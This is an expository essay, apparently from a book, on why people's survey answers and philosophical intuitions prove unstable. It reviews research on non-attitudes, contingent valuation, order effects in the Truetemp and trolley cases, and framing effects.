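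Sturgis and Smith (2010) found in *Fictitious issues revisited* that people in Britain who said they were interested in politics were more likely to evaluate a policy that did not exist, while those who knew more about politics were less likely to. Interest had a stronger link with evaluating the policy when the question about interest came first, perhaps because it is embarrassing to claim an interest and then admit ignorance.

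An opinion constructed from a name may still be stable. Someone who distrusts the government might oppose the Public Affairs Act every time they are asked, and Smith expects such answers to show some consistency. Researchers had to interview the same people again to find out whether their opinions were unstable.

### Converse's non-attitudes

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same Americans gave to political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The correlation between a person's answers two years apart was only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The overall balance of opinion had barely moved, and answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had gradually been changing their minds, the longer gap should have weakened the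 agreement. Converse argued that many people had no real opinion, even on issues that politicians had fought over for years, and chose an answer more or less at random. Such answers became known as non-attitudes.

In its simplest form, his theory divides people into those with a fixed opinion and those who answer as if tossing a coin, which gives a prediction that researchers can test. Suppose that 20 of 100 people have a fixed opinion and 80 toss coins. Between the first two interviews, about 40 of the coin tossers will change sides, and the other 40 will repeat their answer by chance. Among the 40 who changed, the third answer should be unrelated to the second. The remaining 60 are the 20 people with fixed opinions and 40 coin tossers, about half of whom will repeat their answer again, so about 40 of the 60 should give the same answer a third time. If the two sides are evenly balanced,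 the correlation between the second and third answers in this group should be one-third.

Converse tested this kind of prediction on a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and it was almost exactly right. It was close on other questions.

Christopher Achen and others reanalyzed the same interviews and blamed the questions. On their view, as in the thermometer picture, people have stable opinions, but surveys measure them poorly because respondents find it hard to match their opinions to vague wording and a few fixed answers. Smith criticizes both sides for drawing sharp lines where there is a continuum. He also notes that Converse's descriptions of non-attitudes seem to cover both people who have no idea what a question means and people who understand it and sincerely make up their minds on the spot. Only the second group has constructed preferences.

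### A mixed store of considerations

Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people have a store of "considerations", or reasons for favoring one side of an issue or the other, rather than a fixed opinion. These considerations often conflict. When asked a question, people recall a few of them and answer based on the average. Which ones they recall is partly chance, but they are more likely to recall those they have thought about recently.

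In May, a teacher in Zaller and Feldman's data emphatically wanted more government spending because education was in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because the government was too big, and did not mention education.

To see how this could happen, imagine a woman with ten equally weighty considerations about government spending, six for more of it and four against. She answers on the basis of whichever three come to mind. In May she thinks of crowded classrooms, a sick neighbor and her tax bill, and favors more spending by two to one. In June she thinks of crowded classrooms, her tax bill and a wasteful agency, and opposes it by two to one. She has learned nothing in between. There are 120 ways to pick three considerations from her ten, and 80 of them include at least two in favor, so she will favor more spending two-thirds of the time. If her recall in June does not depend on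 her recall in May, the chance that her two answers differ is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 44%. The chance falls as she recalls more, and it falls faster if her store is less evenly mixed:

| Considerations in favor | Recalls one | Recalls three | Recalls five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 48% | 44% | 39% |
| 8 of 10 | 32% | 12% | 0% |

Unlike Converse's coin tosser, this woman has reasons for both answers and a lasting tendency toward one of them. An interviewer might have to ask her many times to detect the tendency.

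Zaller and Feldman tested the model with a 1987 survey that asked people the same questions twice, a month apart, and recorded what they said had gone through their minds. On whether the government should guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, 91% of those whose remarks all favored one side gave the same answer both times. About half of those whose remarks were evenly balanced did so, though there were only seven of them. People may also mention reasons that fit the answer they have just given, which would exaggerate the relationship. More surprisingly, conflicting remarks within one interview hardly predicted whether a person would change sides. The conflict showed up only when Zaller and Feldman compared the two interviews, so people, like the teacher, could be quite sure of an answer that they would contradict a month later.

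The model also explains why an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. In one survey during the Cold War, 37% of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States. When others were first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said they would, presumably because the first question made them think about fairness.

Recent experiments raise doubts about all three explanations. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with other questions in between, and on average 23% changed their answer. Better wording did not reliably reduce this, which is evidence against poorly worded questions as the cause. Putting an identical question before both also made almost no difference, though it should have made answers more stable if people changed them because the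 preceding question brought different considerations to mind.

Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people decide. In one experiment, people voted in four races. In each race, they were told that Candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice and that nothing else was known about the candidates. Anyone who wants the better candidate should choose A every time, but 45% did not. This suggests that people can give unstable answers even when they have very little to recall. It does not refute Zaller and Feldman, whose model includes random recall, and Jenke and King accept that random recall could contribute to the randomness.

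### What people would pay to save birds

Spending and foreign reporters are at least topics people hear about. Economists who use contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay in a hypothetical market, often need a price for something nobody has ever bought. The method became important in 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to claim damages based partly on what wildlife was worth to people who would never see it, and hired a research group to examine how reliable such figures were.

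The group's best-known experiment appears in Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. People in shopping malls said how much they would pay to stop migrating waterfowl from dying in ponds of waste oil. Some read that 2,000 birds died each year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. On average they would pay $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

Strictly speaking, this is the opposite of instability, because a relevant quantity changed by a factor of a hundred and the answers hardly changed. But it creates a similar problem for anyone who treats the answers as measurements. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch proposed that people in such surveys are paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. If so, their answers resemble those about the Monetary Control Act, in that people sincerely express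 a general attitude and the researcher mistakes it for a judgment about something specific.

Exxon's funding is a reason for caution, although Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that the company had no influence on the topics or the work. The questionnaire is a bigger concern because it also described the three numbers of dying birds as much less than 1%, less than 1%, and about 2% of the population. Respondents who paid attention to the percentages could reasonably have thought that all three losses were small.

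In 1992 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency responsible for rules on damage from oil spills, convened a panel to judge the method. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow chaired it, and Schuman, who had studied opinions on obscure bills, was a member. In its report, published in January 1993, the panel concluded that a good survey could be reliable enough to give courts a starting point, but it set demanding standards. Interviewers should preferably meet people in person, remind them of their budgets and of other things they could buy, and ask them to vote for or against a program at a stated cost instead of naming a sum. They should also offer an explicit "no answer" option. If the answers did not vary adequately with the scale of the damage, the panel would consider the survey unreliable unless its designers could show otherwise.

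The economist Richard Carson, who had worked on Alaska's own valuation of the spill, defends the method in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). He concedes that respondents can ignore quantity, but argues that careful design and testing usually prevent it. People may take a badly described good as a symbol of something larger, or doubt that the program will work as described. They may also have a sensible reason that the researcher has overlooked. Suppose a habitat supports five endangered species, and a survey asks some people what they would pay to protect all five and others what they would pay to protect only two. The second group may offer just as much because they realize that buying the habitat will save all five.

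Carson also reexamined an older example. Kahneman had reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to preserve fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area, but he had not published a statistical test, and Carson read his graph as showing a difference of about 50%. Carson found more than thirty other tests that compared separate groups, and in most of them people offered to pay more for more of the good.

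That is good evidence against the claim that people always ignore quantity. But the usual test checks only whether people give the larger program a higher price, not whether the price is high enough. With enough respondents, a survey could pass even if a hundred times as many birds raised the average only from $80 to $95. Carson replies that economic theory does not determine how large the difference should be without strong extra assumptions. This is fair, since people may care less about each additional bird, but it also means that passing the test proves little about the size of the dollar figure. In the experiments on coherent arbitrariness, prices rose sensibly with the length of a noise even though an irrelevant number had set their level.

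### A building code for answers

In *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade argued that if people construct their values while answering, a researcher is more like an architect than an archaeologist, because there are no existing values to uncover or to check the answers against. They proposed a "building code" for survey questions, under which researchers would judge an answer by how the respondent reached it.

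The code addresses faults that can occur at each stage. People may consider too few options or forget goals that matter to them, so the researcher should help them think of more. They may avoid a painful conflict, for instance between birds and money, so the researcher should make them face the trade-off. They may give too much weight to whatever is most prominent in the question, so the researcher should ask in more than one way and check whether the answers agree. All this takes time, and how strict the code should be depends on the purpose. A company that wants to predict what shoppers will buy should copy the conditions in a shop, including the haste. A government that wants to know how much its citizens value a wetland has more reason to help them construct a careful answer.

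However, a careful answer may still be unstable. Two researchers could follow the code but help the same person think of different goals, and so get different values. The code calls for consistency between methods, and checking for it would reveal some of these cases, but researchers would have to ask again later to find out whether the value lasts.

Zaller and Feldman had tried something similar on a much smaller scale. Half of their respondents had to say what each part of a question brought to mind before they answered it. Their answers were no more consistent a month later, although the exercise should have helped by making them recall more considerations. Among the less politically aware, the correlation between the two answers on job guarantees was 0.45 with the extra thinking and 0.68 without it. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the ordinary version of the question explicitly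 let people say that the issue didn't interest them, and many with weak views probably did so. A few prompts also give far less help than Payne and his colleagues had in mind. A single interview about an invented law can show that people will answer without a prior opinion, but not whether they would have kept to an answer they had thought through.

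## Experiments that change the order of the cases

During the Cold War, Americans were about twice as willing to admit communist reporters to the United States if they had first answered a question about American reporters in Russia. This is an order effect, a change in people's answers to a case caused by which cases they read before it. Thought experiments may be subject to order effects too, since philosophers usually present several at a time. The best-known claimed order effect in the theory of knowledge, which concerns the man with the thermometer in his head, has mostly failed to replicate. Order effects in moral cases about runaway trolleys have replicated much more consistently.

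### Mr. Truetemp

In Keith Lehrer's full story, an experimental surgeon implants the device, called a "tempucomp", in a man named Mr. Truetemp. It also makes him accept his thoughts about the temperature without reflection. Lehrer judged that Mr. Truetemp does not know that it is 104 degrees.

Lehrer was arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and she came to believe it by a sufficiently reliable process. Reliabilism explains why someone who sees an apple in good light knows that it is there, and why someone who correctly guesses a coin toss did not know how it would land. It does not require the person to have any idea that the process is reliable. Mr. Truetemp's belief is true and comes from a very accurate device, so reliabilism implies that he knows the temperature. If he doesn't know it, the theory is wrong, so Lehrer's argument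 depends on the judgment about this single case.

In 2008 the philosophers Swain, Alexander and Weinberg reported that this judgment depends on what people have just read. They gave undergraduates a simpler version, in which a falling rock knocks out a man named Charles and rewires his brain so that he is always right when he estimates the temperature around him. He is unaware of the change. A few weeks later, solely because of the rewiring, he comes to believe that it is 71 degrees in his room, and it is. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that Charles knows it is 71 degrees.

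Some students had first read a clear case of knowledge, in which Karen, a chemistry professor, has learned from a leading journal that mixing two floor disinfectants produces a poisonous gas, and shouts a warning to a janitor. Others had first read a clear case of someone who lacks knowledge. Dave sometimes gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, and the feeling is right about half the time, including this time. Students rated their agreement that Charles knows the temperature, and the average was 2.4 after Karen's case, 2.8 when Charles's case came first, and 3.2 after Dave's. They apparently judged Charles by contrast with the person they had just read about.

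Swain and her colleagues suspected that the same thing had happened to Lehrer's readers. Lehrer discusses clear examples of knowledge from perception, other people's reports and mathematics just before he introduces Mr. Truetemp. He might have unintentionally made readers more willing to deny that Mr. Truetemp knows the temperature. If so, reliabilists had been answering an objection that was persuasive partly because of the examples that came before it.

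The psychologist Jennifer Wright found a similar pattern in 2010 with a yes-or-no question. In her first experiment, 55% said that Charles knows the temperature after reading about Dave, compared with 40% after reading about Karen. Only 26% said so after reading about Suzy, who sees a real barn from her car without realizing that the others are painted fronts on a film set. In Wright's second experiment, which used a different version of the story, 84% said that Charles knows after reading about Dave, compared with 57% after a clear case of knowledge. She also asked people how confident they were, which is relevant to whether judgments about strange cases are less stable than judgments about ordinary ones.

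A 2012 follow-up by Weinberg and others found no statistically significant order effect among people with a low or moderate liking for hard thinking. Among those who liked it most, a group of only 28, the effect ran in the opposite direction.

### The replications

Ziółkowski (2019), in *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions*, tried three times to reproduce the 2008 result, once in Polish and twice in English. Each time, people were about equally likely to say the man had knowledge, whichever case they had read first. These experiments were larger than the original but could still have missed a small effect, and none tested Wright's versions.

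In 2023 Ziółkowski and three other researchers published three much larger experiments. They preregistered them, committing to the predictions, sample sizes and main analyses before collecting the data. In the first, 1,626 people rated Charles on the five-point scale, a sample big enough to give a 95% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Agreement averaged 3.47 after Karen, 3.61 with no earlier case, and 3.53 after Dave. The drop after Karen was only a tenth of a standard deviation and barely reached statistical significance on a one-sided test. After Dave, agreement went slightly down instead of up.

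The second experiment, with 740 people, used the same stories with Wright's yes-or-no question. This time Dave's case made a large difference. Of the people who read only Charles's case, 39% said that he knows, compared with 57% of those who read about Dave first. Karen's case again made almost no difference. Reading the barn case first raised the figure to 52%, although in Wright's study the figure was lowest when Charles's case followed the barn case. The third experiment, with 555 people, used a nearly word-for-word copy of Lehrer's story and found no significant effect of any earlier case.

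| Experiment | After a clear case of knowledge | No earlier case | After a clear case of non-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swain and colleagues, average rating | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 2023, first experiment, average rating | 3.47 | 3.61 | 3.53 |
| Wright, first experiment, "yes" | 40% | not reported | 55% |
| 2023, second experiment, "yes" | 41% | 39% | 57% |
| Wright, second experiment, "yes" | 57% | not reported | 84% |
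| 2023, third experiment, "yes" | 65% | 61% | 68% |

The team concluded that philosophers should stop citing the 2008 and 2010 studies as evidence that judgments about knowledge are unstable. It also concluded that Lehrer had not accidentally influenced his readers, because in all three experiments reading a clear case of knowledge first made little or no difference. This second conclusion seems right, at least for the kind of influence that Swain and her colleagues had in mind.

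The rise after Dave is harder to dismiss. The team leaned toward treating it as a false positive, a chance result that looks real. But chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 39% and 57% less than once in a thousand such experiments, and Wright had found a gap of about the same size between Dave and Karen. The third experiment doesn't clearly contradict it either. By a rough calculation from the percentages, the rise after Dave was somewhere between 8 and 28 points in the second experiment, and between a fall of 2 points and a rise of 17 in the third, so a true effect of 12 points would fit both.

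The first experiment is stronger evidence against an effect, since it used the same stories as the second and more people. If the effect of Dave is real, it seems to occur only with a yes-or-no question. The team pointed out that an effect limited to one response format and one version of the story would matter little to philosophy. That is fair to Lehrer, but less reassuring for anyone who collects answers in that format. The format may have mattered more than the order. Among people who saw no earlier case, the average rating was on the side of agreeing that Charles knows, but 61% of those who had to choose between yes and no said that he doesn't. This looks like a failure of procedure invariance, though the evidence is only suggestive because different people gave the two sets of answers.

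The experiments also differed in other ways. In 2008, Swain and her colleagues gave undergraduates four cases each, apparently on paper. The 2023 team recruited adults online and gave each of them at most two cases. Swain's team excluded students who thought that Dave knew how the coin would land, whereas the 2023 team excluded people who failed a question about how often Charles is right. Wright had included her cases in longer, unrelated studies. Exact replications of the original experiments might therefore have given different results, though after Ziółkowski's three failed replications there is no particular reason to expect that.

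### Runaway trolleys

In the case called Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

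Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people series of such dilemmas in opposite orders. They found that order mattered when all the dilemmas in a series were of one kind, but had no major effect in two series that were more varied. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed the results by comparing the ratings of each dilemma separately, and their reanalysis suggests that order also mattered in at least one of the varied series. That series contained Switch and two medical cases, in which saving five dying patients meant killing a healthy person, either by scanning his brain or by removing his organs. On a scale from −5 to +5, agreement with diverting the trolley averaged 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came after the medical cases. The ratings of the medical cases hardly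 changed.

In the series made up only of trolley cases, judgments about Switch shifted in the same way, as did judgments about a case in which pressing a button sends the trolley over a person on a bridge. Judgments about Push did not shift. Because Wiegmann and colleagues were searching old data for a pattern, these results are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. But other researchers had also found the pattern, some of them by accident. In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of participants accepted diverting the trolley when they judged Switch first, compared with 78% when they had just judged Push. Pushing the man was acceptable to 46% in one order and 48% in the other. The philosopher Alastair Norcross noticed that far fewer of his students approved of diverting the trolley if he had first asked them about a surgeon who kills one patient to save five.

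Wiegmann and colleagues inferred from these findings that an unacceptable act lowers the rating of an acceptable one that follows it, but an acceptable act does not raise the rating of an unacceptable one. They also expected the acceptable act's rating to fall more if the cases were more alike. To test this, they placed three cases between Push and Switch, which they called Trap, Redirect and Run Over, so that each case differed only a little from the next. Every case began with an unmanned train heading for three railroad workers whose hearing protection kept them from noticing it. Karl, who worked at the control center, could save them only by doing something that killed someone else.

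First, 100 students at the University of Göttingen each judged a single case, giving a baseline. Then 50 new participants judged all five, half starting with Push and half with Switch. For each case, they rated whether Karl should act, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"), and they could not go back to earlier cases.

| Case | Judged alone | Series starting with Switch | Series starting with Push |
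|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

Ratings for Push were identical in the two orders. Ratings for Switch fell by 1.4 points, enough to change the majority verdict. About two-thirds of those who started with Switch thought that Karl should divert the train, and about two-thirds of those who reached it last thought that he should not. (The paper gives the size of this second majority as 17 of 25 in one place and 18 in another, but the difference between the orders is significant on either count.)

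The individual answers show how this happened. Of the 20 people who started by rejecting Push, 17 also rejected Switch at the end. Of the 17 who started by approving of Switch, 11 rejected Push at the end. In total, 22 of the 25 people who started with Push gave the same verdict on both cases, compared with 14 of the 25 who started with Switch. Starting with Push changed people's answers to Switch and also made their answers more consistent. A researcher who looked only for contradictions within each person's answers would therefore have judged the people who started with Push to be more reliable.

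Fifty participants is a small sample, but the asymmetry has since replicated. In an experiment with 162 people, Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, found that approval of diverting the trolley was 0.6 standard deviations lower after Push, while approval of pushing did not depend on order. They found the same asymmetry in a later experiment. Broeders and colleagues (2011) had argued that the judgment about Push is the less robust of the two, but attempts to replicate the findings behind that view failed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist*, report that judgments about one case in a pair usually shift more than judgments about the other, and that order effects were no weaker in philosophers than in non-philosophers. The size of the Göttingen effect has not replicated as clearly. Its reversal of the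 majority judgment may depend on moving from Push to Switch in small steps, but that experiment did not compare small steps with a single jump.

Order also affects judgments about a trolley case that philosophers have used in an argument. The Loop Case, devised by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, is like Switch except that the side track curves back toward the five. The one person on it is heavy enough to stop the trolley, which would otherwise come around and kill the five anyway. His death is therefore a means of saving them, as in Push, and not just a side effect, as in Switch. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is harder to justify harming someone as a means than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Thomson thought that a few extra yards of track could make no moral difference. If she is right, anyone who may divert the trolley in Switch may also divert it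 in the Loop Case, which counts against the doctrine.

Liao, Wiegmann and colleagues (2011), in *Putting the Trolley in Order*, found that people were less willing to approve of diverting the trolley in the Loop Case when they had just read Push than when they had just read Switch. They argue that this undermines the use of such verdicts as evidence. The comparison alone does not show whether Push lowered the ratings or Switch raised them. Either way, the result is awkward for Thomson's argument, which introduces the Loop Case as a small variation on Switch. Swain and her colleagues had suspected that Lehrer benefited from this sort of order effect, but the same suspicion about Thomson has better support.

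### What carries over from one case to the next

A wish to be consistent would explain why people who reject Push then reject Switch, but it does not explain the asymmetry. The same wish should lead people who approve of Switch to then approve of Push, and it doesn't seem to.

Wiegmann and colleagues propose, as one explanation, that people carry over a reason along with their answer from one case to the next. People usually need a reason to forbid something but not to allow it. A parent who forbids a child to play with knives will have an explanation ready, but doesn't need one for why the child may breathe. Someone who rejects Push first may therefore think, "You must not kill an innocent person", and then notice that Karl would be killing an innocent person in every other case as well. Someone who approves of Switch first has less need of a principle, and so less to carry over.

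Another proposed explanation is emotion. The thought of pushing a man to his death is upsetting, and the feeling may linger and affect how people judge the next case. Switch arouses less feeling, so less of it lingers, and the strong reaction to Push would in any case override a calculation carried over from Switch.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, prefer an explanation based on what people notice about the cases. They compare it to an ambiguous drawing in which most people see four prongs, but see three if they have first looked at a similar, unambiguous drawing. Switch is similarly ambiguous because diverting the trolley has two separate effects, saving the people on the main track and killing the person on the side track. If the trolley broke down just after turning, the people on the main track would still be safe. A reader can therefore focus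 on either the rescue or the killing and leave the other in the background. In Push, the rescue happens only through the man's death, so a reader can think of the killing without the rescue but not the reverse.

On this theory, a first case changes the verdict on a second when two conditions hold. Readers must be able to pick out the first case's most noticeable feature on its own in the second case, and people must give the two cases clearly different verdicts when they judge them separately. The killing stands out in Push, and readers can then pick it out in Switch, so they approve of Switch less. The rescue stands out in Switch, but nobody can separate it from the killing in Push, so the verdict on Push doesn't change.

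The theory and the emotional explanation predict different results for a reversed version of Push. Three people are on the track, and their bodies would stop the train before it reached a fourth person farther along. A bystander can push the three to safety, but the train will then kill the fourth. Here the death follows from the rescue, so a reader cannot think of the killing without the rescue. If an unpleasant feeling lingers after Push, it should lower approval of this act too, while Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory predicts no change. Mihailov and colleagues report that approval did not change.

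Mihailov and colleagues then removed most of the emotion from the cases. In one experiment, a remote-controlled trapdoor dropped the man onto the track, so nobody had to push him. Order changed the size of the gap between the ratings of this case and Switch, but it did not significantly change the ratings of either case alone, so the result gives only weak support to any theory. Another experiment replaced the people with teacups. A toy train was about to smash five cups, and someone could divert it toward a single cup. In the counterpart of Push, the only way to stop a toy truck was to throw a cup at it. Among the 311 people who rated whether the person should act, diverting the train got lower ratings when it came after throwing the cup, and throwing the cup got higher ratings when it came second.

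Lingering horror can hardly explain an order effect with teacups, and neither does Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory. Throwing the cup has the same causal structure as pushing the man, so under their theory order should not have changed judgments about it. Mihailov and colleagues call the two-way effect a puzzle and say that it needs replication. Perhaps people generally tend to repeat their last answer when a similar case follows, but order doesn't change their judgments about Push because those are unusually firm. Few people have firm views about throwing teacups. The tendency also depends on the question, since a separate group of 333 people, who judged whether the person had broken a household rule against breaking cups, showed no order effect.

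### When a changed answer is learning

In 2015 Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected to how philosophers had interpreted such results. In most studies, people judge each case as soon as they have read it. When they judge Switch, people who read Push first have therefore considered a case that people who started with Switch have not, and they may have learned from it, as a juror learns from new evidence. Horne and Livengood call the resulting changes "updating effects", and count a difference as a genuine order effect only if it remains after everyone has read all the cases.

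Probability theory makes the distinction precise. Suppose a woman begins with even odds that diverting the trolley is permissible. Considering Switch multiplies those odds by 4, and considering Push multiplies them by 1/2, because it reminds her how bad it is to kill someone. If she reads only Switch before answering, her odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If she reads Push first and then Switch, her odds are 1/2 × 4, or 2 to 1, which is 67%. The two answers differ, but neither is irrational, because each reflects everything she had considered by then. If she answered only after reading both cases, the order would make no difference, because 4 × 1/2 equals 1/2 × 4.

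The effect of Push on Switch could be learning of this kind. Someone might reject Push, conclude that it is wrong to kill an innocent person, and then see that the bystander in Switch would also be killing an innocent person. This is an ordinary moral argument by analogy. The conclusion may be wrong, because the difference between a means and a side effect may matter, but people often improve their moral views through such arguments. The trolley experiments cannot rule out such learning. In Göttingen, participants who started with Switch rated it before seeing any other case, and the computer did not let them change the rating, so they could not revise it after seeing the others.

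This defense is compatible with the asymmetry. If Push is evidence about Switch, Switch should also be evidence about Push, but evidence has less visible effect on a firm opinion. Suppose someone puts the odds against pushing the man being permissible at 20 to 1, and approving of Switch halves them to 10 to 1. The probability that pushing is permissible rises only from about 5% to 9%. If the same person puts the odds in favor of diverting the trolley at 2 to 1, and disapproving of Push halves them, the probability falls from 67% to 50%. A survey could easily detect the second change and miss the first. This explanation works less well for the experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, in which nearly half the participants accepted pushing the man, so opinion had plenty of room to move, though the people on each side may have been sure of their answers.

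Learning from the cases cannot justify a difference in answers between people who have all read the same cases before answering. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect only after they had judged cases like Push and cases like Switch, and their answers still depended on which had come first. Horne and Livengood accept that this measures a genuine order effect. They also point out that a sequence is sometimes evidence. For example, a smile that turns into a frown means something different from the reverse. But there the sequence is part of what happened, whereas the order in which a questionnaire presents two imaginary trolley cases has no bearing on whether it is worse to kill someone as a means.

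Horne and Livengood add that perception also shows order effects, yet nobody concludes that people should stop trusting their eyes. An order effect alone is a poor reason to reject a whole class of judgments. The size of the effects and the number of cases they affect matter more. In Truetemp, a clear case of knowledge shifted ratings of Charles by a tenth of a standard deviation, while in the trolley cases, Push shifted ratings of Switch by six times as much. Horne and Livengood also doubt that reading two dilemmas permanently changes what a philosopher believes. It probably doesn't, but a short-lived influence is enough to make answers unstable, since a different case may shift them the other way a week later.

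Researchers could test how much of the effect in the trolley experiments is learning by having participants judge every case again after reading them all, with permission to revise their answers. The earlier difference between the two groups would look like learning only if they then agreed about Switch. Agreement would mean that the participants had not been irrational, but researchers still could not rely on their first answers. If someone approves of diverting the trolley but would withdraw her approval after reading one more case, researchers should not record that approval as her settled view.

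## Experiments that change the wording or the setting

People who read Push before Switch have considered an extra case, so their answers may differ because they have learned something. Differences between groups that read the same facts in different wording or settings can't be defended this way. Changes in wording have affected answers in many experiments. Changes in setting once seemed to have almost as much effect, but most of those findings have failed to replicate.

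### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known experiment on wording in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths:

| | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | Program A saves 200 people | Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody |
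| Deaths | Under Program C, 400 people die | Under Program D, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so A and C are the same program, and so are B and D. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. Yet 72% of those who read about lives saved favored the certain option, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths. If the two groups were otherwise alike, between 50% and 94% of such people would choose differently in the other version. McDonald, Graves and colleagues note in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021) that other researchers have often replicated the result.

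The two versions may not be fully equivalent for readers, because Program A doesn't mention the other 400 people. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. For those readers, A is better than C, so they are right to prefer it. This may explain part of the effect. It fits the lung cancer study less well, because people there read how many patients out of 100 had lived or died, and those numbers are hard to interpret as minimums.

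### Pooling the studies

McDonald and colleagues combined the results of 109 articles covering 146 experiments and 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same options either by their good outcomes or by their bad ones. In studies that compared separate groups, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, this would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 69% of it.

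The effects vary widely around this average. After allowing for sampling error, McDonald and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.10 between studies, or a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.50, about 95% of them lie between −0.1 and 1.1. So the wording has a very large effect on answers in some experiments and none in others.

The average is also probably too high. Small studies with small effects were scarce among the published results, and a suspicious number of studies were right at the threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this by adding 93 imaginary studies, enough to make the pattern of results symmetrical. This reduced the average to 0.22 but did not eliminate the effect. The 0.22 figure is rough because the method assumes that the gaps come from unpublished studies.

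Of about 243 effects, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from variants of it (for example, with a different catastrophe or a different number of lives), and only about 36 from other problems. The average effect was 0.55 for the original problem and 0.46 for the variants and other problems combined. Since the variants produced effects about as large as the original did, the other 36 must have been smaller, perhaps around 0.3 by a rough calculation that gives every result equal weight. It made no significant difference whether lives were at stake, whether the participants were students, or whether they were tested online.

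The disease problem is also not well suited to a study of moral judgment. McDonald and colleagues excluded experiments in which people gave a choice or a preference instead of a moral judgment, but in the disease problem people say which program they favor. Someone could favor Program A without thinking it wrong to adopt Program B.

Results from other cases are more mixed. Petrinovich and O'Neill found that answers to trolley problems depended strongly on whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the one. But *Reliability of Moral Decision Making*, which tested 1,040 people on the classic trolley dilemma, found no significant difference in their choices. A smaller change of wording had a smaller effect in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, where people judged 15 cases using one of four adjectives. They were slightly more likely to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate"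 than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". This difference need not be a framing effect, because the words differ in meaning. For example, lying to a friend may be wrong even if nobody has forbidden it.

### How many people would change their verdict?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of McDonald's co-authors, uses framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from any other belief. If equivalent descriptions produce opposite verdicts, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. He argues that a way of forming judgments that often goes wrong is unreliable, so people shouldn't trust such judgments without independent support.

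Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts much of this but asks how often the wording or order changes the verdict. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if the chance of error is as high as 45%. To show that moral judgments are this unreliable, he would need evidence of large framing effects, not just statistically significant ones.

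Demaree-Cotton illustrates her method with a 1996 experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron. In the story, Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda, a model year in which a third of the cars break down at 50,000 miles. Kathy asks him which year had the defect. He lies, and she buys the car. Participants rated how immoral this was in three versions, with Nick and Kathy as strangers, acquaintances and friends. When the version with strangers came first, 88% rated the lie as worse between friends than between strangers. When the version with friends came first, 66% did. From this difference of 22 percentage points, she infers that 22% of people would have given a different verdict in the other order and 78% would have given the same one.

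She did this for every relevant study she could find. Across 30 statistically significant effects, an average of 80% of people would have given the same verdict either way, ranging from 60% to 96%. She thinks this is probably enough for a judgment to be justified until someone gives a reason against it. Most of the studies varied the order of cases, and only a few varied the wording. She left out the disease problem because it involves making a choice. By her method, only 50% of people would have answered it the same way in both versions.

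The 80% figure is an upper limit, because the gap between two groups shows only the minimum share of people who would switch. Demaree-Cotton assumes that nobody moves against the general trend, but in the Mazda experiment as few as 54% might have kept their verdict. McDonald and colleagues object that her method hides differences between people and between kinds of judgment.

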